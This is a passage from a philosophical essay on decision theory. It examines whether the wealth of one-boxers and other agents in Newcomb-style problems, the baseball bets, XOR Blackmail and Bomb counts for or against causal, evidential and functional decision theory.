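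Wells adds a variant in which the player can look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. A follower of EDT knows that she will take both boxes if she looks, and taking both is a sign that the million isn't there. If she doesn't look, she will take one box. With a 90% accurate predictor, she will pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking, which equals the stakes for EDT in the original problem.

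If the fee is smaller, she still ends up richer than a follower of CDT, who looks and then takes both boxes. But the richest players are those who pay no fee, look, and take only one box even when they can see that it is empty. According to both CDT and EDT, it is irrational to leave $1,000 behind and take an empty box, so something other than good choices must explain why these players are rich.

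Followers of CDT do no better than followers of EDT in either of these cases. In 2008, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which they apparently do better. Two baseball teams, the Yankees and the Red Sox, play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game, a bettor must place one of two bets.

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | Gain $1 | Lose $2 |
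| Bet on the Red Sox | Lose $1 | Gain $2 |

A perfect predictor tells her beforehand whether she will win her bet, but not which team will win. If she hears that she will win, betting on the Red Sox means gaining $2 and betting on the Yankees means gaining $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet means losing $1 and the Yankees bet means losing $2. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox every time. But the Red Sox win only one game in ten, so her average result is

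0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70.

Arntzenius argued that CDT recommends the Yankees every time. The announcement alone says nothing about which team will win, so the bettor should still think the Yankees 90% likely to win. Her average result is then

0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70.

Followers of CDT steadily make money on these bets, while followers of EDT steadily lose it.

### Which people to compare

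Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent. They base this objection on the philosopher Michael Dummett's account of when someone can coherently believe that she can affect the past. They also argue that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of acts.

Their objection about averages is easier to follow with figures. Suppose that people place 1,000 bets on each team.

| | Told they will win | Told they will lose | Overall average |
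|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees bettors | 900 bets, gaining $1 each | 100 bets, losing $2 each | Gain of $0.70 |
| Red Sox bettors | 100 bets, gaining $2 each | 900 bets, losing $1 each | Loss of $0.70 |

Among people who hear the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox always do better. The Yankees bettors are richer overall only because they hear good news nine times as often. A bettor knows which announcement she has heard, so on this view she should compare herself only with others who heard it. Ahmed makes the same point about transparent boxes. Once a player has seen that the million isn't there, getting it is no longer a foreseeable result of anything she might do.

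This closely resembles what causal theorists say about Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers do better both among people with full boxes and among people with empty ones. But unlike the player with an opaque box, the bettor knows which group she is in.

Schwarz accepts that followers of EDT don't "foreseeably" do worse in the betting example, in Ahmed's sense of the word, but he asks why that sense should be the one that matters. Judging a rule by the return a chooser can expect, given her evidence and the act she chooses, amounts to judging it by whether it agrees with EDT, so the argument for EDT would have EDT as a premise. The argument would also lose much of its appeal, because it seemed at first to require only that we watch who gets rich, and anyone watching the baseball bets would see the Yankees bettors get rich.

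Schwarz thinks comparing people's winnings is relevant only if they all face the same choice. "The same choice" can be defined in at least three ways, and who wins more depends on the definition.

| What everyone in the comparison must share | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Baseball bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general description of the problem | One-boxers | One-boxers | Yankees bettors |
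| What they know when they choose | One-boxers | Two-boxers | Red Sox bettors |
| Everything outside their control | Two-boxers | Two-boxers | Yankees bettors, in nine games out of ten |

To compare how well people do, Ahmed groups them by what they know, and Schwarz groups them by what they can't control. Supporters of FDT treat people with full and empty transparent boxes as facing the same problem. Schwarz admits he has no argument for his method that would persuade someone who didn't already accept it, but he thinks nobody else has one either.

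Wells finds another fault in the baseball example. CDT recommends the Yankees every time only if the bettor has no opinion about which bet she will place, which Arntzenius acknowledged in a footnote. Suppose she hears that she will lose her bet and is fairly sure that she will bet on the Yankees. The Yankees will then probably lose, so CDT recommends the Red Sox. As she comes to expect to bet on the Red Sox, the Yankees look better again. Betting on the Yankees has the higher causal expected value only while she thinks she is less than one-third likely to do it. A follower of CDT who understands this can't rely on herself to keep betting on the Yankees. Before the series, she would pay a small fee to silence the predictor, just as a follower of EDT would.

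In 2018 Adam Bales argued that the debate is deadlocked. He proposed that comparing people's returns can show who chose rationally only if their circumstances were the same apart from their choices and whatever those choices made a difference to. Both sides can accept this condition. But if making a difference to something means causing it, the comparison between one-boxers and two-boxers is unfair, because the contents of their boxes differed and their choices didn't cause that, whereas if it means being evidence of it, the comparison is fair. So the argument works only for someone who rejects the causal reading and has therefore, in effect, already rejected CDT. Bales thinks an argument for CDT that simply assumed the causal reading would be equally bad.

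Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden had tried to escape this deadlock with a case in which a perfect predictor puts money in three crates and the player takes one. People who take crate A get $1,000,000, and those who take crate C get nothing. But B never holds less than A and sometimes holds more, so a follower of CDT will not take A. Once she is sure of that, C looks at least as good as B and possibly better. Hare and Hedden conclude that if she knows how she reasons, she will take C and get nothing. Bales replies that by then all three crates are empty, so she couldn't have done better, and a causal theorist has no reason to call her irrational. Bales's reply seems right, but the case is more embarrassing for CDT than Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer can at least point to the $1,000 that her choice gained her.

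### A coin toss with a predictor

The reply from opportunity suggests a better test. If chance gave everyone the same opportunities, causal theorists could accept that the richer players had chosen better. Wells constructs a case of this kind, which he calls Newcomb Coin Toss:

1. A distributor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice in a box.
2. A predictor forecasts whether the player will buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free.
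3. If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that she will take it for free, the predictor turns a light on. If it holds the invoice and the forecast is that she will buy it, he turns the light off. Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide.
4. The player can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.
5. She then buys the box or takes it for free.

Buying the box looks pointless, since it holds the same thing whether she buys it or takes it for free. CDT always recommends taking it for free, because that saves $3,000. But once a follower of EDT has seen whether the light is on, buying becomes good news. If the light is on and she buys the box, for example, the box must hold the cheque, because the predictor would have turned the light off if the box held the invoice. With a perfect predictor, EDT values her options as follows.

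| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Take the box for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |
| Buy the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |

So she will buy the box whatever the light shows, but before she looks, she hopes not to buy it. The coin alone determines what is in the box, so before she sees the light, buying the box is worth −$2,000 on average and taking it for free is worth $1,000. She therefore pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 a round on average, while a follower of CDT doesn't pay the fee and gains $1,000.

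Wells concludes that this time the difference in wealth reflects the quality of the choices, and that EDT is false. He offers two-boxers a taunt of their own: "when it's fair, why ya poor?" The case needs a much more accurate predictor than Newcomb's problem does, because with these sums EDT recommends buying the box only if the predictor is right at least about 97% of the time.

A follower of EDT could avoid the loss if she were able to bind herself beforehand to take the box for free, so one might blame her poverty on her inability to do so. Wells answers that the follower of CDT can't bind herself either, so this inability doesn't explain why only one of them loses money.

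Weatherson reports that Ahmed, replying to Wells in 2020, argued that the players aren't in equivalent situations when they decide about the fee. One knows that she will use EDT in the next step and the other knows that she will use CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen if they don't pay. Weatherson notes that a follower of CDT who expected to switch to EDT would pay the fee too. But he thinks Ahmed's objection would also defeat the original argument for one-boxing, because the players' beliefs differ in Newcomb's problem as well. A follower of CDT expects the opaque box to be empty, while a follower of EDT expects it to be full.

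Ahmed could perhaps answer that in Newcomb's problem both players agree about how likely the million is given each choice, but when they decide about the fee, they disagree about what is likely to happen if they don't pay it. This difference is real, but treating it as decisive requires comparing the players by their probabilities conditional on each act, which is how EDT compares options.

### Wealth created and wealth inherited

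A causal theorist could deny any connection between rational choice and riches, but that is hard to accept when money is all the players want. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) looks for a connection that a two-boxer could accept. The paper is a dialogue between Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took both. After several failed attempts, Chloe decides that the sign of rationality is long-run wealth creation, not long-run wealth. An heir who squanders part of a fortune, for example, may still be rich without being a good investor.

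To measure how much wealth an act creates, Chloe imagines making the same choice many times. She works out what the act would bring her on average and subtracts what the other option would have brought her in the same circumstances. For a choice between acts A and B, this is

Σ P(K | A) × [V(A, K) − V(B, K)],

where K stands for each possible state of things outside her control, and V for how much she gets from an act in that state. The probabilities depend on the act, as they do in EDT. But any money that would have been there either way cancels out, so Chloe doesn't count it as something she earned.

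Two other games test the idea. In the door game, a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors he thinks the player won't open. In the envelope game, the predictor is right 90% of the time. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if he expects the player to take Y, and nothing if he expects her to take X.

| Choice | Average winnings | Average from the other option | Wealth created |
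|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

Chloe's rule is to choose the act that creates more wealth or destroys less. It recommends two-boxing and permits opening either door. One of her earlier proposals counted an act as irrational if the alternative would have paid more in the same circumstances, which made opening either door irrational.

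Erica asks why they shouldn't just look at how much each player's fortune grew when she chose. Chloe replies with a version in which the predictor pays the million into the player's bank account the day before, and the player decides only whether to take another $1,000. A one-boxer's fortune then doesn't grow when she chooses, yet the two versions don't seem to differ in any important way.

In the envelope game, causal decision theory requires Chloe to take envelope X, which brings her an average of $10, while Erica takes envelope Y and gets $20 every time. Chloe's defence is that Erica leaves an average of $70 behind, whereas she leaves only $10. This is harder to accept than the defence of two-boxing, because a two-boxer would have been worse off with one box whatever the predictor had done, whereas Chloe knows in advance that nine times out of ten she will open an empty envelope when she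 could have had $20.

Erica isn't persuaded about Newcomb's problem either. She agrees that leaving the $1,000 didn't cause the million to be there, but she thinks she deserves credit for the million because her choice was evidence of it. So Chloe's measure makes the causal theorist's position clearer without giving a follower of EDT any reason to adopt it.

Gallow doesn't think causal theorists should accept every case of long-run poverty. In *Escaping the cycle*, he describes a decision in which CDT seems to make its followers exploitable and poor. He argues that they can avoid the inconsistent choices that cause this if they better understand when one decision is part of a larger one.

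### A case where hiding the coin pays

Weatherson uses Gallow's theory to build another case in which followers of EDT do worse. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin then guesses how it landed. The demon has already predicted what she would announce after heads and after tails. If the announcement gives him no useful information, he guesses at random. The player's payoffs, in units of value, are as follows.

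| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, EDT recommends Down. If the player says Down, the demon has almost certainly foreseen it and will guess correctly, which gives her 44. If she says Up, he has almost certainly foreseen that she would say it however the coin landed, so he will guess at random, and she can expect only 34. But because a follower of EDT says Up only after heads, her answer reveals how the coin landed, so she never gets the 400 and averages 42.

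On Gallow's theory, the player should also say Up after tails. When the demon expects Up, Up pays her 34 and Down would have paid 22, so she gains 12 by choosing Up. When the demon expects Down, Down pays 44 and Up would have paid 40, so she gains only 4 by choosing Down. The demon therefore learns nothing from her announcement, and she averages 127. Weatherson notes that some versions of CDT give the same advice as EDT here, so not every causal theorist does as well.

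Ahmed's complaint about Wells's case doesn't apply here, because after tails the player believes that she would have said Up after heads and that the demon knew this, whichever theory she follows. But Weatherson is criticising arguments from riches, not trying to refute EDT. He thinks they prove too much, since they favour one theory in some cases and its rival in others. If the 400 were any positive number below 60, followers of EDT would be richer. Yet that payoff is possible only after heads, where the theories agree, and it doesn't affect what the player should do after tails, where they disagree.

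Weatherson concludes that these arguments are about which theory it would have been best to adopt from the start. On EDT, as on CDT, an agent should choose the best act in her current situation, so EDT's defenders can't consistently use these arguments. He leaves open whether people who judge theories in some other way can use them. His reasoning is convincing as a reply to followers of EDT, and it also means that causal theorists can't treat their own successes as proof that they are right.

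### Poor, rich and ridiculous

If neither side can win this argument, it is puzzling that the taunt feels so powerful. Bourne and Caddick Bourne suggest that the taunt makes two-boxers look absurd without showing that they are irrational. They compare a two-boxer to a woman who isn't superstitious and walks under a ladder despite a superstitious friend's warning. She immediately trips, her keys fall down a drain, a car squashes her hat, and a bird relieves itself on her. She had no reason to avoid the ladder, and these mishaps don't give her one, but they make her look exactly like someone who should have listened.

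Newcomb's problem can make both players look absurd. The two-boxer looks too stubborn to become a millionaire, while the one-boxer looks like someone who refused a free $1,000. If the one-boxer's box turns out to be empty, she looks even sillier than the two-boxer. If a two-boxer asks why she isn't richer still, she can borrow Lewis's reply and say that the full $1,001,000 is reserved for the irrational. Bourne and Caddick Bourne regard looking absurd as a real drawback, but an aesthetic one that doesn't undermine the rationality of either choice.

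This plausibly explains why the taunt embarrasses people it doesn't convince. The ladder comparison fits less well when the problem repeats. Someone who had an accident after every ladder would eventually have reason to reconsider her views about ladders, but a two-boxer who keeps finding empty boxes sees only what she and the one-boxer both expected.

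## Judging a theory by how its followers do

Weatherson complained that arguments from riches show only which theory it would have been best to adopt from the start. Some philosophers agree that this is what the arguments show, but don't consider it a flaw. They think an act is rational if it comes from the most successful way of choosing, even when a different act would have had a better result on that occasion. On this view, a one-boxer only has to show that people who choose as she does end up better off, not that leaving $1,000 behind did her any good.

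### Dispositions that pay

Gauthier gave the idea its best-known form in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He used "disposition" to mean a settled tendency to choose in a certain way. He proposed that a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other, and that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational. He was thinking mainly of bargains. If people can tell what others are like, those who keep agreements will find partners, and those who break them whenever they would gain by it will not. In Parfit's hitchhiker, only the traveller who is disposed to pay gets out of the desert. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to pay the driver even in the city, where paying gains the traveller nothing.

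Parfit agreed that it can be rational to acquire a disposition of this kind, but he denied that it must then be rational to act on it. His best-known counterexample, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", named after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe, and may well kill the whole family even if the man complies. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, and begs the robber to shoot the children he loves. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Taking the drug was rational, but it would be strange to say the same of what the man does under its influence.

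Parfit (2001) discusses a case in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that involves no drug, so it avoids the objection that a drugged man isn't really choosing. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide what he is disposed to do. One has a bomb and becomes someone who always carries out his threats, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. This normally works, because there is no point in threatening him. But suppose the man with the bomb threatens him by mistake, demanding a coconut. On Gauthier's view, it is rational to refuse and be blown up, since ignoring threats was the best disposition to have. Parfit thinks the man was rational to become a threat-ignorer but would be irrational to ignore this threat.

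In a later paper, *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier held that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never committed to it. The hitchhiker should still pay, because he is alive and only $1,000 poorer. The threat-ignorer should hand over the coconut, because he is better off enslaved than dead. A government that threatened nuclear retaliation but was attacked anyway should not retaliate. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects that the new view is less successful than the old one when threats are involved, because an enemy who can predict the government will know that it won't retaliate. Gauthier had first judged acts by the success of dispositions, but he ended up limiting which dispositions count by whether the resulting acts seemed sensible.

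### "Rational agents should win"

Yudkowsky doesn't accept any such limit. In *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, an essay written before the paper on FDT, he writes that "Rational agents should WIN." He would begin with the people who leave with the most money, work out what kind of agent they are, and only then decide what to call reasonable. He thinks we should drop any way of reasoning that predictably leads to losing, however sensible each step looks.

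Yudkowsky's main argument is about envy. Joyce says that his two-boxer, Rachel, can wish she were like Irene, the one-boxer, and still think she chose correctly, because she wants Irene's options. Yudkowsky answers that the predictor rewards Irene only for her predicted choice. It makes sense to envy someone's genes if there is a prize for having them, but a person who envies only someone else's choice could make the same choice.

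But Rachel has a reply. If the million isn't there, copying Irene now will only cost her $1,000. She envies Irene because the predictor expected Irene to refuse the money, and Rachel can't change what he expected of her. The online essay *Decision Theory Anti-realism* uses a similar argument to question this way of judging theories. It describes a "Floating Decision Theory" that agrees with CDT about everything else but tells people who fall off the Empire State Building to float gently to the ground. Floating would be much better than falling, but this doesn't count in the theory's favor, because nobody can float. For a causal theorist, getting the million out of an empty box is equally impossible. A follower of FDT would reply that the comparison assumes the box would still have been empty if Rachel had been going to leave the $1,000.

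Yudkowsky also raises the stakes. In his example, your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal. The transparent box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. He asks whether you would still want to do what causal theorists call reasonable. But the stakes are also higher if CDT is right. If the opaque box is already empty, a parent who takes only that box leaves behind the one serum that might have saved her child. Raising the stakes therefore makes the correct choice more important without showing which choice is correct.

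### Testing acts and testing theories

Greene offers a more careful argument for judging theories by success. He compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing a drug, who varies the treatment, keeps everything else the same, and sees how many patients recover. A decision theorist can run a similar test as a thought experiment, comparing how well agents do instead of how many patients recover. The theorist can vary either the act or the decision theory as the independent variable.

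Greene draws on Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, so they would match only half the time. But a large majority of people say "heads". If four out of five do so, two strangers will match 68% of the time. Schelling thought that whatever rule works best in such a game is rational to use, even if nobody can derive it from first principles. Greene wants to treat decision theories the same way.

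The following table shows how the choice of test affects the results.

| What varies | What stays the same | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Smoking Lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act doesn't cause | Two boxes | Two boxes | Smoke |
| The act | Only what the act is no evidence about | One box | Two boxes | Refrain, unless the tickle defence works |
| The theory | Everything the theory doesn't cause | One box | One box | Smoke |

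CDT compares acts while holding the prediction fixed. EDT lets the prediction vary with the act, so its comparison measures correlation instead of causal influence.

When we vary the theory, agents adopt it before the predictor studies them. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, agents with a one-boxing theory average $799,000 more than those with a two-boxing theory. The theory causes the whole difference, because it affects what the predictor finds. Greene therefore thinks that someone who cares only about causes can favour one-boxing. He thinks the dispute is about what to vary, and that framing it as one between causal and evidential expected value is a distraction.

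The same test favours smoking in the Smoking Lesion. Adopting a theory cannot give anyone a lesion, so lesions should be equally common among people whose theory recommends smoking and people whose theory recommends refraining. Suppose everyone enjoys smoking and 10% of each group have the lesion. With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, 10.8% of each group will get cancer, and the smokers will average $893,000 while the refrainers average $892,000. So a theory that does well in both problems must recommend one-boxing and smoking, as FDT does.

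These tests also have to deal with false beliefs. Nozick's player had enormous confidence in the predictor, but the predictor may not have been reliable. If he was a fraud, one-boxers might have gone home with nothing. Greene proposes comparing results in an imagined situation where all the agent's beliefs relevant to the choice are true. Otherwise the test would measure the effects of her mistakes as well as of her theory. He thinks blaming the theory for those mistakes would be as absurd as blaming a flu treatment for failing to cure people who only think they have flu. He also assumes that agents have unlimited time and ability to reason, unless the aim is to find a theory for people who don't.

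Greene tests theories instead of acts because he finds it odd that the more rational of two people should do worse when both have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. He says causal theorists can't avoid this by claiming that the predictor rewards irrationality, because the predictor rewards people for being likely to take one box, whatever their reasons. He thinks causal theorists should accept that rational agents sometimes end up poorer.

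A causal theorist can accept this and still object to Greene's description of equal luck, because causal theorists count finding a full box as part of a player's luck. Greene would reply that a full box isn't luck if the player's own theory caused it. Both have a point, because the player's theory did cause the box to be full, but the player's present choice did not.

### When a theory comes too late

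Greene's test starts when an agent can adopt a theory. If the prediction came before she was born, no theory she adopts can affect it. He says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not how rational she is.

This also excludes some Newcomb cases. Neal's predictor relied on traits such as height and brain volume, which adopting a new decision theory doesn't change. By Greene's reasoning, a theory that recommends taking one box against such a predictor would only cost its followers $1,000 each, just as refraining from smoking does in the Smoking Lesion. MacAskill makes a related objection to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor knows only where the player comes from. Nobody has modelled the player's reasoning, so FDT seems to recommend taking two boxes. MacAskill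 thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, in which case FDT would recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb cases.

It is also unclear how much modelling is enough. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a full statement of FDT would need an account of when two procedures are similar, and of what would have been different if a procedure had given another answer. Until someone provides that account, nobody can say exactly how FDT's followers would do in many of these cases.

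Other theories of this family have trouble with timing too. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to plans she has made. If she first hears about the predictor when the boxes are in front of her, she has no plan to stick to and will take both. Christopher Meacham proposed that agents should do whatever they would have bound themselves to do before they had any evidence. Greene points out that such an agent, if she reasons causally, would bind herself to one-boxing only if she thought the prediction might not have been made yet. It is hard to see how someone without any evidence could have an opinion about whether it had. Greene's dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), had proposed following the plan with the highest expected value "at the beginning". In 2018 he found none of the proposals by Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham entirely satisfactory, though he thought FDT might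 avoid Meacham's difficulty.

MacAskill also doubts that success can settle the matter, because "FDT gets the most utility" might be a claim about acts, agents or procedures. Moral philosophers distinguish what makes an act right from the method people should use to choose. For example, an act utilitarian believes the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but she may do more good by following a rule against lying than by trying to calculate the results of each lie. Similarly, a causal theorist could recommend training children to take one box while believing two-boxing is rational. She could then use Greene's experiments to decide which theory to teach, but not to determine which is true.

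### What makes a test fair

If the success of a theory's followers counts in its favour at all, the test has to be fair. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The theory is terrible, but its followers would get rich if a predictor paid a million dollars to anyone who used it. Causal decision theorists sometimes suggest that Newcomb's problem is rigged in favour of one-boxers in the same way.

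Greene responds by admitting only theory-extensional problems, in which the rewards may depend on what the agent chooses or is predicted to choose, but not on which decision theory she uses. Newcomb's problem qualifies because anyone can get the million by being predictably disposed to take one box, whether she follows EDT, follows FDT or just dislikes transparent boxes. The prize for alphabetical decision theory does not qualify, because someone who made the same choices for another reason would get nothing.

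A reward for following a particular theory proves nothing about that theory, because someone could offer the same reward for following any other. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, another could just as easily kill everyone who follows EDT. Greene compares this to a drug trial in which someone poisons every patient who receives the drug. The patients on the placebo will do better, but the result won't show whether the drug works.

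Yudkowsky and Soares use a slightly stricter standard. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. This rules out a case in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to people she predicts would take both boxes if they ever faced Newcomb's problem. Followers of FDT would miss out on the money because of what they would do in a different problem. Greene's definition doesn't seem to exclude this case, since the mind reader rewards people for their predicted choices, whatever theory they follow.

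Even the stricter standard leaves some hard cases. Suppose I have a program that follows FDT, and I fine anyone who acts as it does. A program that follows CDT may escape the fine, but an identical program never will. The fine depends only on behaviour, yet the game is plainly unfair to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say the fair comparison would be with a game in which followers of CDT have to act differently from a copy that follows CDT. They don't know how to state a general rule for finding such comparisons. They claim only that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

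These senses of fairness also differ from the one Wells had in mind when he gave both players the same chance of a cheque. A problem's setup can make no reference to people's theories and still give one-boxers better opportunities than two-boxers. So a causal theorist can agree that Newcomb's problem is theory-extensional but deny that it's a fair contest.

### XOR Blackmail

Evidential theorists have their own difficult case. Soares and Fallenstein's story about a scandal showed that followers of EDT may pay for good news, and Yudkowsky and Soares tell a simpler version called XOR Blackmail. "XOR" is a term from logic that means exactly one of two things is true. A homeowner has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies or makes mistakes finds out whether it does. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of the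 following is true:

- There are no termites, and she will pay when she gets the letter.
- There are termites, and she will refuse to pay when she gets the letter.

The letter explains all this, so once she has read it, she knows that the house is free of termites if she pays and has them if she refuses. Under EDT, paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing is worth −$1,000,000, so she should pay. Under CDT she should refuse, because paying cannot remove termites. Under FDT she should also refuse, because being a person who pays affects whether she gets the letter but not whether the house has termites.

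The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, because the homeowner could know everything about her own desires and still be unsure about the termites, and her choice would still be evidence about them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that EDT tells her to pay even if she already expects to pay.

To see what the policy costs, suppose that termites infest one house in a hundred.

| | 1,000 owners who would pay | 1,000 owners who would refuse |
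|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 10 | 10 |
| Owners who get the letter | 990 | 10 |
| Average loss among owners who get it | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss among all owners | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Overall, owners who would pay lose $990 more on average. They have just as many termites and also send money to the predictor.

A commenter on *FDT in an evolutionary environment*, an online discussion of a paper about FDT, defends paying by arguing that the letter rules out every possibility in which the homeowner pays and has termites, so paying saves her $999,000. The figures in the table are consistent with this, since owners who receive the letter and pay are much better off than those who receive it and don't. Ahmed and Price made a similar comparison among bettors, saying that a person should compare herself only with others who have the same evidence.

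But the predictor sends the letter to refusers only if they have termites and to payers only if they don't, so the two groups of recipients were bound to differ. It is hard to believe that paying does the homeowner any good. A follower of EDT can reply that she isn't trying to affect the termites and only wants the act that leaves her with the best prospects given her evidence. That reply is consistent, but since EDT's followers don't end up richer in this case, she can't also recommend the theory on the grounds that they do.

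### Bomb

MacAskill's case, called Bomb, is meant to do the same for FDT. A player must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the player and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. The player is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect and will never meet another predictor.

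CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, but MacAskill argues that FDT recommends Left. As Schwarz explains, a follower of FDT asks what would happen if an option were the right one according to FDT, not what would happen if she took it. If FDT recommended Left, the simulation would have taken Left too, the box would be empty, and she would save $100.

MacAskill thinks this violates "Guaranteed Payoffs", a principle that he thinks any theory should satisfy. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what situation she is in and what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. No theory about how to handle uncertainty should matter here, because there isn't any uncertainty. Someone might object that the player can't be absolutely certain there is a bomb, but MacAskill says a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

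The essay *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* discusses Bomb as the first of MacAskill's objections. Supporters of FDT usually defend its advice by comparing how players do across all cases. Players who would take Right, even after reading such a note, pay $100 practically every time. Players who would take Left practically always find it empty and pay nothing, and only one in a trillion trillion of them burns. At that rate, being disposed to take Right is worth the money only if the player would pay more than $100 trillion trillion to avoid burning to death, yet people accept far greater risks to save far less when they cross a road to reach a cheaper shop.

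This is a good reason to want the disposition, at least before the prediction. But the player has read the note, and if she takes Left, she will burn. On this defence, she should give weight to a vast number of cases in which the box is empty, although she knows that hers isn't one of them. Like Parfit's threat-ignorer when he hears the demand for a coconut, she has a disposition that nearly always protects her, but she is in a rare case where it doesn't.

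A defender of FDT also could not easily dismiss Bomb as too strange to matter, since Yudkowsky and Soares accept similar advice in a more ordinary case. A blackmailer who predicts that her victim will pay starts a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. If she predicts that the victim will refuse, she doesn't start it. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment for 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Then refusers lose $900 on average, and payers lose $1,000. Because of this $100 difference, FDT recommends refusing, even to a victim who already has the blackmail letter, knows that the prediction was wrong, and will lose $1,000,000 by refusing. If the error rate were slightly above 0.1%, FDT would recommend paying.

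One could also try to defend FDT's advice by suggesting that the player might be the simulation. Neal used this possibility to argue that CDT can recommend one-boxing. That possibility doesn't help much here, because with even a small chance of being the real player, she would be risking a horrible death to save $100.

MacAskill's principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, isn't neutral, though, because it also requires a player to take both transparent boxes and the hitchhiker not to pay once he is safe. Anyone who has accepted FDT's advice in those cases has already rejected the principle, and Bomb only makes the drawback of doing so more obvious, though the drawback is still serious. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an online essay by a supporter of FDT, quotes a critic as saying that hardly any academic decision theorists accept FDT. The essay admits that FDT may have problems with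 its definitions, and it sketches a version meant to avoid MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections.

### How much each problem should count

Every theory discussed so far does worse than some rival in at least one known problem. To say which is most successful overall, we need to know how much each problem counts. Greene quotes Meacham's suggestion that we have some reason to favour a theory if we expect its followers to "generally be richer". Which theory's followers would be richer depends on which problems they generally face.

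The table compares the average results of people with different theories. "Naive EDT" is EDT without the tickle defence.

| Problem | Naive EDT compared with CDT | FDT compared with CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 90% accuracy | $799,000 ahead | $799,000 ahead |
| Smoking Lesion | $1,000 behind | Equal |
| XOR Blackmail, one house in a hundred infested | $990 behind | Equal |
| Bomb | Equal | $100 ahead, with one death in a trillion trillion cases |

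Suppose, for illustration, that the theories disagree only in Newcomb cases and lesion cases with these payoffs. EDT's followers then gain as much in one Newcomb case as they lose in 799 lesion cases, so they earn more than CDT's followers if Newcomb cases are more than 1 in 800 of the total. This threshold depends on the payoffs. If the prize in the opaque box were only $10,000, one-boxers would get $7,000 more per case than two-boxers, and Newcomb cases would have to be more than 1 in 8 of the total.

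Causal theorists reject the calculation because they don't credit the $799,000 to the one-boxers' choices. By their count, one-boxing loses $1,000 in every Newcomb case and refraining loses $1,000 in every lesion case, so EDT does worse however common each kind is. Followers of EDT needn't accept the calculation either. If the tickle defence works, they smoke and lose nothing in the lesion cases. If it doesn't, they can say that EDT does better in both problems, because EDT values refraining at $979,000 more than smoking. The threshold of 1 in 800 matters only to someone who already agrees with Greene that we should vary theories and see what they cause.

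FDT is never behind in the table, however we weight the problems, but this depends on which problems we include. Suppose we add the mind reader who rewards people for being likely to take both boxes, and she too is right 90% of the time. Two-boxers would average $900,000 from her and one-boxers $100,000. If people met her as often as they met Newcomb's predictor, CDT would be slightly ahead of FDT over the two problems. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude her problem as unfair, so their claim for FDT relies on a definition of fairness that they admit they can't yet state precisely.

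Bomb counts in favour of FDT in this table, though MacAskill regards it as one of the strongest objections to the theory. The death is so rare that it barely affects the average. Someone who thinks a single clearly irrational act refutes a theory won't be persuaded by the act's rarity.

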